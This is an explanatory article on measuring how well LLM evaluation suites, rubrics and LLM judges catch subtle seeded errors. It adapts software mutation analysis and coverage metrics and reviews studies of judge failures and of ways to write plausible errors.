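# Measuring whether evaluation suites catch subtle errors in model outputs

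## How seeded errors test an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite measures a language model's performance with a set of test questions, a grader that judges each answer, and a rule that turns the grader's verdicts into a score. The grader may be a person, a set of unit tests for code, a rule-based checker or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to mark another model's answers. Many judges use a rubric, a list of criteria that they score one by one. Suites of every kind can give full marks to an answer with a near-miss error, which is a mistake that matters in an otherwise good, well-written answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers put known errors into good answers and count how many the suite catches.

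*MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for writing rubrics, gives a detailed example of one such error. The question was how many words people speak on Earth in a day. The original answer assumed 6 billion speakers, each talking for an hour a day at 130 words a minute. It multiplied 130 by 60 to get 7,800 words per speaker, then multiplied by the number of speakers to reach about 47 trillion. A language model then changed 7,800 to 78,000 in three places and left the rest alone, which made both multiplications wrong by a factor of ten. The judge gave both versions 100 out of 100 on a seven-item rubric. One item required arithmetic with "no major calculation errors", and the judge gave the altered answer 4 out of 4 on that item, then did the same in three further runs. A lenient marker could decide that the error isn't "major" because the final estimate is still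 right, but anyone who took the per-person figure from this answer would have a number ten times too high.

### Where an error gets through

A suite can only catch errors that its questions bring out. If no question involves converting units, a model that is bad at converting units loses no points for it. Editing errors into answers cannot expose this gap, because the suite has no unit-conversion answers to edit.

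Even when the error does appear, the rubric may not cover it. Yang and colleagues added a false claim to a tahini recipe, that toasting sesame seeds fully removes their oils. The rubric covered things like the ingredients and the order of the steps, but not factual accuracy, and the score stayed at 100. The same gap is more serious in medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted clinical errors in answers to questions from three medical benchmarks. They illustrate the problem with a dose a hundred times too high that leaves the score indistinguishable from the original's. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the dosage errors agreed that every one could change a patient's diagnosis or management. But the rubric scores did not separate answers with a dosage error from the originals better than chance on any of the three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues conclude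 that missing criteria are the main limit. A rubric writer can foresee that an answer should send a patient with chest pain to a doctor, but cannot list every dose a model might mention.

In the word-count case, a suitable criterion existed and the judge still failed to apply it. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found the same failure on a larger scale. They studied CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a mathematical solution only if the final answer is right and an LLM judge approves the reasoning. They took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer as it was. Three judges accepted 93, 98 and 92 per cent of the altered solutions, compared with 93, 98 and 90 per cent of the unaltered ones. Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number affected the later steps, so some of the edits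 may have been trivial, but acceptance should still have dropped if the judges had been checking the steps at all.

Sometimes a judge identifies an error but deducts too little for it, or nothing at all. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges described a planted error correctly in their explanations but left the score unchanged. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares LLM judges with expert markers on students' mathematics, includes two cases in which the judge names the student's key error and still marks too generously. Improving the judge's ability to find errors would not fix these cases, because the fault is in how it turns its findings into marks.

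Finally, scoring can hide an error that the judge has caught. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, each marked out of 4, and the judge takes two marks off one of them. The answer's score falls from 100 to 95, but the average across a suite of 500 questions falls by only a hundredth of a point. Some scoring rules hide even outright rejections. With 64 attempts at each question, CoT-Pass@k can count a question as solved if a single attempt has the right answer and the judge's approval. In one experiment, Taşaltı and colleagues compared this score with one that ignores the judge, over sixteen combinations of benchmark, model and length limit. The two scores were identical in all sixteen. The judge had rejected some solutions, but never all the solutions with the right answer to any one question.

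### Mutation analysis in software

Programmers faced a similar problem much earlier. When a program passes its tests, the program may be right or the tests may be weak. To find out which, *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed changing the program slightly and seeing whether any test fails. This method became known as mutation analysis or mutation testing.

```
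def fare(age):
    if age < 12: return 5
    return 10
```

A program charges a fare of 5 for children under 12 and 10 for everyone else. If `<` is replaced with `<=` in the age check, 12-year-olds also pay 5. A test that checks the fare of an 8-year-old misses the change because both versions return 5. Checking the fare of a 12-year-old catches it, because the test expects 10 and the altered program returns 5.

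The altered program is a mutant. The instruction "replace `<` with `<=`" is a mutation operator, and a tester can apply it wherever that symbol occurs. A test suite detects a mutant, or in the jargon "kills" it, if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. Otherwise the suite misses the mutant, which "survives". The suite's mutation score is then

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

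where an equivalent mutant is one whose change does no harm. A suite that detects 30 of 40 mutants, two of them equivalent, scores 30/38, or 79 per cent. Each survivor also shows the tester what is missing. As Cummings (2019), in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, summarises the 1978 procedure, the programmer keeps adding tests until the suite detects every mutant, and only then counts it as adequate. The method has since spread to industry: Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, cite reports of its use at Google and Meta.

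### From programs to answers

When the method is applied to a language model's evaluation suite, a good answer, called the base output, replaces the program, and the grader replaces the tests.

| Term | Testing a program's tests | Testing a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A program that passes its tests | A base output |
| Mutation operator | "Replace `<` with `<=`" | "Put in an arithmetic error; keep the assumptions and the final estimate" |
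| Mutant | The program with `<=` | The answer with 78,000 |
| Detected | Some test gives a different result | The grader flags or penalises the mutant |
| Mutation score | Share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests detect | Share of non-equivalent mutants that the grader detects |

Studies differ in what they count as "detected". Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, tested LLM judges that compare class diagrams, which are drawings of the concepts in a software system, with a written description of the system. One of their operators deletes a class and records the defect in words, for example that the class Library is missing. The judge lists the problems it finds, and the mutant counts as detected if any of them is close enough in meaning to the record. Yang and colleagues count an error as detected if the total mark falls by at least 8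 points out of 100, or the mark on any single item by at least 2. They included the second condition so that averaging could not hide a heavy penalty on one item. If a judge names an error but doesn't lower the mark, the error counts as detected under the rule for diagrams but not under the rule for marks. The rule for marks is the relevant one for a suite that produces a score.

Testing an LLM judge differs from testing software in two further ways. First, a unit test normally gives the same verdict each time, but an LLM judge may not, so Taşaltı and colleagues took three judgments of every solution and used the majority verdict. Second, a program passes its tests before anyone mutates it, whereas a judge may mark down a good answer. A grader that rejected everything would detect every mutant, so a mutation score means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the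 grader flags as wrong.

### The two assumptions

A programmer can make more mistakes than any tester could seed. Mutation analysis therefore seeds a manageable set of small changes and relies on two assumptions to judge mistakes in general from the results. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state both assumptions formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that real mistakes are mostly small departures from correct work. Let P be a program, P\* the function it computes, and f the function its author intended. If the author was competent and understood the task, then either P\* = f, or some program Q "close" to P has Q\* = f.

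The other is the coupling effect: tests that catch simple errors tend to catch complex ones as well. If tests distinguish a program P from its mutants, a small set of programs very close to it, they should also distinguish P from all the other programs close to it. Budd and colleagues proved this for decision tables, simple programs in which combinations of yes/no conditions select actions, provided that each rule in the table has its own distinct set of actions. They also gave a counterexample that lacks this requirement. One table acts when conditions 1 and 3 agree, and another acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree. Eight test inputs are enough to detect every mutant of the first table, yet the second table gives the same results on all eight and different results on other inputs. Coupling is therefore only a tendency, and its strength in practice has to be measured by experiment.

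The competent programmer hypothesis is doubtful for language models. A model can misread the question, settle on the wrong diagnosis and argue for it throughout, or answer when it should have asked for more information. Changing a single number or phrase would not correct such an answer. The hypothesis has limits in software too, where Wang and colleagues note that fixed rules for altering code often fail to capture the variety of real faults. The coupling hypothesis is also open to doubt. Taşaltı and colleagues found that two of their three judges were worse at catching a more extensive error. When only the final answer of a solution was replaced with a wrong number, these two judges accepted 18 and 34 per cent of the results. When the same wrong number replaced the right one throughout the solution, they accepted 25 and 54 per cent. The third judge's acceptance rate fell from 71 to 62 per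 cent.

These doubts matter much more for high mutation scores than for low ones. A judge that gives full marks to an answer containing 130 × 60 = 78,000 has failed to penalise an arithmetic error, whatever errors models usually make. But a suite that detects 95 per cent of its seeded errors is good at catching real errors only if the real ones resemble the seeded ones.

### Fault seeding

Fault seeding is a related practice that was originally meant to assess a program, whereas mutation analysis assesses the tests. In fault seeding, someone plants a known number of errors in a program by hand, testers look for errors of any kind, and the share of planted errors they find is used to estimate how many real ones remain. Mutation analysis generates its errors from written operators, so another team can repeat the exercise and compare results operator by operator. Results from hand-planted errors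 depend heavily on the ingenuity of whoever planted them.

Studies of LLM judges borrow from both methods. Taşaltı and colleagues made all their edits with fixed text-replacement rules. Doddapaneni and colleagues defined 22 categories of error, had GPT-4-Turbo write the altered answers, and then had people check every one. Both studies aimed to test the judge, so they belong with mutation analysis, regardless of how much manual work went into the errors.

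### Why agreement with human labels is not enough

The usual way to validate an LLM judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. This is a reasonable check of whether the judge is broadly right about ordinary answers, but it can hide a complete failure on near-miss errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a near-miss error and the rest are plainly good or plainly bad. A judge that marks the other 950 correctly but misses all 50 errors agrees with careful human markers 95 per cent of the time.

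Early studies of LLM judges reported strong correlations with human ratings. Doddapaneni and colleagues later gave five widely used judges answers with planted errors, and on average the judges failed to detect the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. Those judges were 2024 models, but the acceptance rates for altered mathematics come from judges in use in 2026.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. The study that introduced CoT-Pass@k supported its choice of judge by showing that larger judges agreed with it. Taşaltı and colleagues point out that two judges that both rely on the final answer will agree without either having checked the reasoning. Rubrics have a similar problem. According to Farrow and colleagues, one common way to validate them is to check whether the grader and an expert agree on individual criteria. The two can agree on every criterion even when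 the answer contains a dangerous dose that none of them covers.

Human labels can also be unreliable. In the study of class diagrams, Delcourt and colleagues asked annotators with relevant expertise whether the problems reported by the judges were real. Two annotators labelled each of 428 reports, and they agreed 65 per cent of the time. They saw only reported problems, so they could not label defects that the judges had missed. With a mutant, whoever made the edit knows what is wrong before marking starts, provided that the edit really did make the answer worse.

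## What coverage metrics show and what they miss

Coverage is the share of items, such as lines of code, required facts or kinds of question, that a suite exercises. Measuring it doesn't require mutants, so it is an easy first check. It can show that a suite has no test for something, but not whether the suite would detect an error in what it does test.

### What to count

In software, statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of branches that the tests exercise, such as both outcomes of an `if`. Multiple condition coverage requires every combination of the conditions in a decision, so a decision with n conditions needs 2ⁿ tests.

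In the fare program from the previous section, tests for ages 8 and 30 run every line and take both branches, so statement and branch coverage are both 100 per cent. The test for age 12 is the only one of the three that detects the `<=` mutant, but adding it changes neither figure.

A rubric's coverage is the share of required points that it includes. Someone first has to write those points down, either as a list of facts that a good answer must contain or as an expert's reference rubric. To measure the coverage of a set of test questions, the evaluator lists the kinds of input that matter and counts how many appear in the set.

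| Coverage of | Formula |
|---|---|
| Statements | Statements that the tests run ÷ all executable statements |
| Branches | Branches that the tests take ÷ all branches |
| Required facts or criteria | Reference items that the rubric includes ÷ all reference items |
| Kinds of input | Kinds with at least one question or test ÷ all kinds on the list |

A test suite can have high coverage of one kind and low coverage of another. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions, then checked which boundary values the tests supplied. On average, the tests that ran covered over 93 per cent of cases for true-or-false inputs, but only 34.8 per cent for null inputs (missing values), 38.8 per cent for empty inputs and 23.8 per cent for negative numbers. Line coverage would not reveal this gap, because tests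 that use only ordinary values can run the same lines as tests that include these values. Shi and colleagues counted a value as covered whenever a test supplied it, regardless of what the test checked, so their more detailed figures still measure only which inputs the tests use.

The same count works for suites that test language models. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools. Its general tasks draw on 19 simulated services, such as email, calendars and inventory. Across the suite, some services appear in dozens of tasks and at least one appears in a single task. By the formula above, a service with one task counts as fully covered, though one task gives an agent little opportunity to make the mistakes it is prone to. Leaving a kind of work off the list also does not lower the percentage.

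A coverage figure can also mislead when it excludes test suites that didn't run. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the suites that DeepSeek models wrote came close to 100 per cent line coverage when they ran, but they didn't run for 75 to 93 per cent of the classes under test.

### A checklist with full coverage and no detection

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook at 3,000 metres and what to do about it. A good answer explains that air pressure falls with altitude, that water therefore boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C, and that the pasta needs more time. An evaluator writes one yes/no item for each of these topics, then makes three copies of the answer and puts one error in each.

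| Checklist item | Seeded error | Item still met? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer say how altitude affects air pressure? | "Air pressure rises with altitude" | Yes |
| Does it give the boiling point of water at that height? | "About 70 °C" | Yes |
| Does it give advice on cooking time? | "Take the pasta out sooner" | Yes |

The checklist covers all three topics, but a judge that applies the items as written gives every mutant full marks, so the mutation score is zero out of three. If the evaluator changes the middle item to "Does it put the boiling point at about 90 °C?", the checklist detects one of the three mutants. Topic coverage stays at 100 per cent because both versions include an item about the boiling point.

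### Coverage and fault detection in software

Software researchers have spent decades trying to establish how well coverage predicts fault detection. This is difficult because adding tests tends to raise both, so a suite with high coverage may detect more faults simply because it is bigger.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of suite size. They took five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and their developers' tests. They drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's tests, for a total of 31,000. They measured three types of coverage for each suite and counted how many mutants it detected.

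They scored detection in two ways. The raw score is the ordinary mutation score. The normalised score counts only mutants in code that the suite runs. The two are related:

raw score = share of mutants in code that the suite runs × normalised score

Inozemtseva and Holmes give an example in which suite A covers 50 per cent of the code and detects 80 per cent of the mutants in that code, while suite B covers 60 per cent and detects 70 per cent. If the mutants are spread evenly, the raw scores are 40 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B. B scores higher although A more thoroughly tests the code it covers.

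The study compared coverage with detection using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two measures rank the suites identically and −1 when the rankings are opposite. When suite size was ignored, τ between coverage and the raw score was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. The correlation always fell when only suites of equal size were compared. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the raw-score correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was generally low for the normalised score and moderate for the raw score, and stricter types of coverage did no better than simple ones.

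The study has two weaknesses. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent, without inspecting any of them. This removed up to 35 per cent of a program's mutants, possibly including the errors that its developers habitually overlooked. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found the strongest relationship. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites later work by Chekam and colleagues in which detection rose significantly only at high coverage.

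*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a rival study by Gopinath and colleagues presented at the same conference, started from the observation that developers seldom choose between suites and usually want to know whether the one they have is good. It compared suites across 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutant detection better than stricter types of coverage did. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this might be an artefact, because suite size is so closely tied to coverage that its effect is hard to isolate in a model that already includes coverage.

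Six years later, Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises the practice of fixing suite size. It argues that developers don't aim for a certain number of tests, and that random draws are a poor model of how they work. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size fixed is bound to weaken the correlation between coverage and fault detection. The paper also objects on statistical grounds to studies of single real faults, where each suite either finds the fault or doesn't. If 90 per cent of suites find it, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.58, however close the underlying relationship. This last objection does not apply directly to the 2014 experiment, which scored suites on thousands of mutants, but the others do.

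Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults from open-source Java projects. They considered tests in random order, building some test sets by keeping each test that added coverage and others by keeping each test that detected a new mutant. At equal size, the coverage-guided sets found at least as many faults as the mutant-guided ones, and both did better than random selection. But coverage-guided selection stopped much earlier, when no remaining test added coverage but some could still detect new mutants. This is more consistent with the 2014 results than the dispute suggests, because coverage is a good guide to which test to add next even though it is a poor measure of whether a suite is finished.

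Studies of real projects also suggest that coverage is a poor guide to how well tests catch bugs. *RM-RF* (2026) describes an industrial study at Meta in which many accepted tests added no line coverage but substantially raised mutation scores. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* describes a study of 100 open-source Java projects in which Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Bug reports are a rough measure because popular programs attract more of them, but a strong effect of coverage should have been visible.

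*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines 101,123 tests that 11 language models, some in two configurations, wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, configurations with higher average branch coverage tended to catch more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 over 13 data points. Coverage was much less useful for comparing suites from a single model, where the correlation was typically below 0.2.

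When the models were given the buggy code instead, the correlation was weak in every comparison. One buggy method reported that two pieces of text were different when they had the same content but different data types. The model treated this as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Such a test covers the faulty line and passes because of the fault. A rubric can have the same problem if its author copies the required facts from a reference answer that contains a mistake.

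Testers can also measure how much of a task's description a test set covers, without any code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) found that, among test sets of the same size, those covering more of the prompt detected more faults. With three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detection by 7 to 9 percentage points. The gain vanished in larger sets, which already detected most faults.

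### Coverage in rubrics

Rubrics have no lines to count, so researchers compare them with criteria written by people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and selected many of the pairs because the worse answer looked more impressive. Annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Five automatic methods then generated rubrics for the same questions. The main measures were

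rubric recall = human criteria matched by a generated criterion ÷ all human criteria

hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion ÷ all generated criteria

Recall ranged from 26 to 54 per cent, and the hallucination rate from 54 to 76 per cent. "Hallucination" is a harsh word, because an unmatched criterion may be a sensible one the annotators didn't think of. Some omissions were serious, though. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it passes an answer that assumes 3 per cent and fails one that asks for the rate.

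Low recall made the models less accurate judges. Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to pick the better answer in each pair. The models were right 47 to 60 per cent of the time with rubrics they had generated themselves, and 73 to 85 per cent of the time with the human rubrics. Every model gained at least 22 percentage points. Sampling more generated rubrics did not close the gap.

Even so, the best judges reached only about 85 per cent when given every human-written criterion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous preferences and partly to judges that failed to apply the criteria. In one case the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B did not provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. Rubric recall would not reveal this failure, because it compares two lists of criteria and involves no grading. It also would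 not reveal a gap in the human list. The annotators worked only from the question, so they had no reason to write a criterion about a false claim that a model might add to its answer.

An automatic method can also generate the right criterion and then discard it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, generated rubrics for due diligence, the checks a company makes before a merger or major contract. They tested their method on four tasks, each with 58 to 73 expert-written criteria. The method produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, and these matched 87.6 per cent of the expert criteria on average. A rubric that long is impractical, so the method ranked the candidates and kept the highest-ranked. The top 60 matched only 34.9 per cent of the expert criteria, and even the top 200 matched only 72.2 per cent.

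Karkehabadi and colleagues recovered the full 87.6 per cent coverage when they selected 60 candidates with the expert rubric in view, so the candidates themselves were good enough. The automatic ranking placed candidates higher if they resembled many others in the pool, so the selection could include several versions of a common requirement and omit a rare one. An evaluator who reports coverage for the whole pool would greatly overstate the coverage of the rubric in use.

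Those percentages also depend on what counts as a match. A language model judged the matches without a human check, and it accepted two criteria as equivalent if they expressed the same requirement in different words. One expert criterion requires the summary to include "total contract value of $43.2 million". A generated criterion that requires only the total contract value could count as a match, and a summary with $34.2 million would then pass. Karkehabadi and colleagues applied a stricter test to one of their development tasks, and 24 of the 30 elements that remained uncovered required figures. A loose matching rule therefore risks hiding gaps in the details that near-miss errors affect.

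The remaining option is to ask people whether a rubric is complete. Ye and colleagues had two computer science PhD students review the rubrics for 180 of the *Claw-Eval* tasks, along with the task descriptions and the evidence available to the grader. The students judged that 96.1 per cent of the rubrics adequately covered the conditions for success. The figure was lowest, at 92 per cent, for tasks involving images, video and other media. A careful reader can spot a forgotten requirement this way without a reference rubric. But the reviewers did not try the rubrics on answers with known errors, so the audit could not show whether a grader would enforce them.

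In another *Claw-Eval* experiment, an LLM judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the official grader found by running its rules as code. The judge had the full record of each agent's conversation and tool calls, as well as the grader's source code, so it had all the safety rules. Human reviewers confirmed that all 12 were real violations. When the judge also received the logs from the simulated services, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. *Claw-Eval* avoids the problem by checking these rules with code. A suite that used this judge instead would have the same coverage but miss 44 per cent of these 27 violations.

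### What a coverage figure supports

Low coverage proves that an evaluation suite has a gap. This holds strictly in software, because a test cannot detect a fault in code that it never runs. If 70 per cent of the mutants are in code that the tests run, the mutation score cannot exceed 70 per cent. The gap is just as certain when a suite has no questions of a particular kind, such as unit conversion. For rubrics, low coverage proves a gap only if the missing criterion matters and the judge keeps to the listed criteria. A judge may deduct marks for an error that no criterion mentions, but an evaluator can't count on that.

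High coverage does not guarantee a high mutation score. If 70 per cent of mutants are in covered code, the score could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against setting a fixed percentage as a target.

There is still a good case for measuring coverage first. A coverage tool needs one run of the tests, whereas mutation analysis has to test many altered programs. Checking which kinds of input a question set includes requires only a list and some counting. Reference rubrics take more work because an expert has to write them, but the expert can do so before any model has answered the questions. Seeding errors requires someone to collect good answers first and then edit them.

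Coverage also identifies specific gaps, such as a line of code that no test runs, an omitted criterion or a kind of input with no questions. Filling those gaps first avoids using mutants to test for errors that the suite cannot detect. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most effective procedure at every stage was to add tests until coverage could not be increased further and then switch to mutants, which is close to how Google uses mutation testing.

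## Writing errors plausible enough to be missed

A coverage check can show that a rubric has an item on dosage, but testing whether the item works requires an answer with a wrong dose. The wrong dose also has to be believable. Almost any judge would notice an answer that told a patient to take 40,000 tablets, so that test wouldn't show whether the judge catches doses that are wrong by a factor of two.

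### The seeding procedure

The evaluator starts by collecting base outputs, preferably real answers of the kind that the suite will grade. They don't have to be perfect, but each must be good enough that the planned change makes it worse. In their study of judges for class diagrams, Delcourt and colleagues give the example of a diagram with a superfluous class, which a change could improve by deleting that class. They inspected 79 difficult cases from pilot runs and confirmed that 69 of the changes made the diagram worse, while the other 10 did little harm. They kept all 79, which may make a competent judge's score slightly too low.

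*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four types of error to test judges that choose the better of two answers, and limits what each type can change. A factual fabrication adds one plausible but unsupported claim. A logical reversal flips one relationship, such as cause and effect, but keeps the wording and tone almost the same. An overclaim removes the hedges from a qualified statement. An omission deletes one limiting condition, such as a legal exception or a reason not to take a drug, from an answer that still seems complete.

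Li and colleagues wrote 523 errors of each type. Equal numbers are a sensible default because a judge can be good at catching one type and bad at catching another. In the 2024 tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 8 of 91 coherence errors but 63 of 74 wrong numbers. A test set made up mostly of coherence errors would have made it look like a reliable judge.

The evaluator then writes an operator for each type, setting out what it changes, when it applies and what must stay the same. For example:

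- **Change:** replace one intermediate result in a calculation with a plausible wrong number.
- **Applies when:** the answer shows at least two steps of working, and a later step uses the result.
- **Keep:** the method, the wording and every figure that does not depend on the altered one. Recalculate the figures that do.

The last instruction prevents the edited text from revealing the error. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"; Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer about American independence in which a model changed the date of the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The answer still ends by saying that Congress had voted for independence two days earlier, on 2 July. A judge could catch this error by counting days, without knowing any history.

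Each copy of the base output should receive only one error. Gharsallah and colleagues instead added errors cumulatively over four levels, which suited their aim of testing whether scores fell steadily as answers got worse. But if a judge first lowers its score at the third level, nobody can tell which error was responsible. The drawback of single errors, as Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge, is that real work often contains several defects that interact.

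Finally, the evaluator records the original text, the new text, where the error appears in the answer, why it is wrong and how severe it is. Severity is the harm the error would cause if a reader relied on it. This is separate from subtlety, which is how hard the error is to notice. For example, a misspelt middle name in a citation may be almost impossible to spot and do no harm, while a reversed safety instruction can be dangerous even if it is obvious.

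A severity scale doesn't need many grades. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how serious language models' errors are, uses nine levels from "correct" upwards, but its pilot with human ratings reliably distinguished only six of them. Three grades, such as minor, moderate and serious, are easier to apply consistently.

At this point the altered copy is only a candidate and needs checking, because the change may not be a real error. Farrow and colleagues, for instance, had a model check that each clinical error was of the intended type, could affect the patient's care and fitted the surrounding text.

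### Rules, models and real defects

Fixed rules are the easiest way to produce errors, since a program can apply them thousands of times, but they take no account of meaning. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) describes a time-zone library that gave wrong results for negative offsets because its author forgot to take an absolute value. StrykerJS, a standard mutation tool for JavaScript, has no rule that would create this bug. A programmer could easily add one, but adding similar rules for every function that people forget to call would produce far too many mutants.

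Tip and colleagues therefore asked a language model to write the errors. Their tool, LLMorpheus, uses rules to choose a fragment of code and replaces it with the word "PLACEHOLDER". It then shows the model the original fragment and asks for three buggy replacements, each with an explanation of its effect. The results include calls to the wrong function and listeners attached to the wrong event, which are mistakes a programmer might make. However, some of the "errors" are harmless. Of the undetected mutants (altered programs) that the researchers inspected from one model, 78 per cent changed the program's behaviour and 20 per cent were equivalent to the original.

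Models can also write believable errors in prose. Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert corrupt the answers to 20 questions at the same four levels as their model-based method. Two evaluators then compared the 80 pairs without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 82.5 per cent of cases, and the remaining preferences leaned slightly towards the model. The evaluators agreed little more than chance would predict, so the test shows mainly that the versions were hard to tell apart. Gharsallah and colleagues also found one edit that left the essential answer intact and another that made the answer contradict itself.

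Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, measured the trade-off on 851 real Java bugs. They mutated the corrected code and counted a bug as imitated if tests that expose it also detected at least one mutant. These are some of the results:

| Method | Real bugs imitated | Mutants that compile | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT, fixed rules | 40.1% | 100% | 0% |
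| Major, fixed rules | 66.9% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with the BugFarm prompt | 58.6% | 74.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o with the LLMorpheus prompt | 68.5% | 67.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o with six real bugs as examples | 89.9% | 76.4% | 7.8% |

About a quarter to a third of GPT-4o's mutants didn't compile, and more than 7 per cent duplicated the original code or each other. But the best prompt imitated far more of the real bugs than either set of rules. The model alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o with the BugFarm prompt did worse than Major. The prompt with real examples also produced the most mutants of the three, which gave it more chances to imitate each bug. Many of the bugs were public before the models were trained, so the models may have memorized some of them.

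An evaluator who seeds errors in prose faces the same problems but has no compiler to reject the failures, so someone has to read the altered answers to find those that no longer make sense. Duplicates are also likely, because a model repeatedly asked for a factual error may keep changing the same prominent date. A simple remedy is to tell the model which sentence to alter, much as LLMorpheus uses a placeholder to mark the code to change.

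Evaluators can also draw errors from real bad outputs. Yang and colleagues derived their operators from pairs of better and worse model answers. For code, *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a tool that searches 130,000 real bugs for the ones most similar to the code in hand and shows them to the model as examples. In one case, the retrieved bug involved confusing rows with columns, and the model then replaced a call that counts rows with one that counts columns in a different program where the same confusion was plausible.

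SMART also divides the code into small sections and trains the model further on mutants that resemble real bugs. It raised the average rate of real-bug imitation to 93 per cent, from 58 per cent with the earlier prompt that used six fixed examples. The share of mutants that were not duplicates rose from 87 to 96 per cent, and the share that compiled rose from 89 to 90 per cent. Mutants can therefore be made more realistic without making fewer of them valid, provided that a large collection of real errors is available. Such a collection is biased because it contains only errors that somebody noticed.

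### OpenAI's hand-planted bugs

Experts can plant errors that would mislead other experts. OpenAI used this approach to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that points out bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

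These explanations made later ratings of critiques more reliable. Raters who saw an explanation agreed more often on whether a critique had found the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or raised trivial complaints. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a reference bug.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI gave the contractors access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces.

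The bugs were hard for people to find too. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent around 50 minutes on each review and caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT.

But McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. This is partly because the comparison included only natural bugs that human raters had already caught. Still, the mismatch led the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues call the difference a key limitation and suggest training models to insert more typical errors instead.

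| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Cheap and exactly repeatable | Limited range; no account of meaning |
| A model told to write an error | Varied errors that suit the context | Harmless, incoherent or duplicate edits |
| Defects mined from bad outputs | Errors that models really make | Only errors that someone noticed |
| Experts | Subtle errors with reliable explanations | Slow; shaped by individual habits |

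Evaluators can combine these sources by using a rule to choose where the error goes, a model to write it based on a mined example, and an expert to review the result or add errors that the model didn't produce.

### Eleven operators for class diagrams

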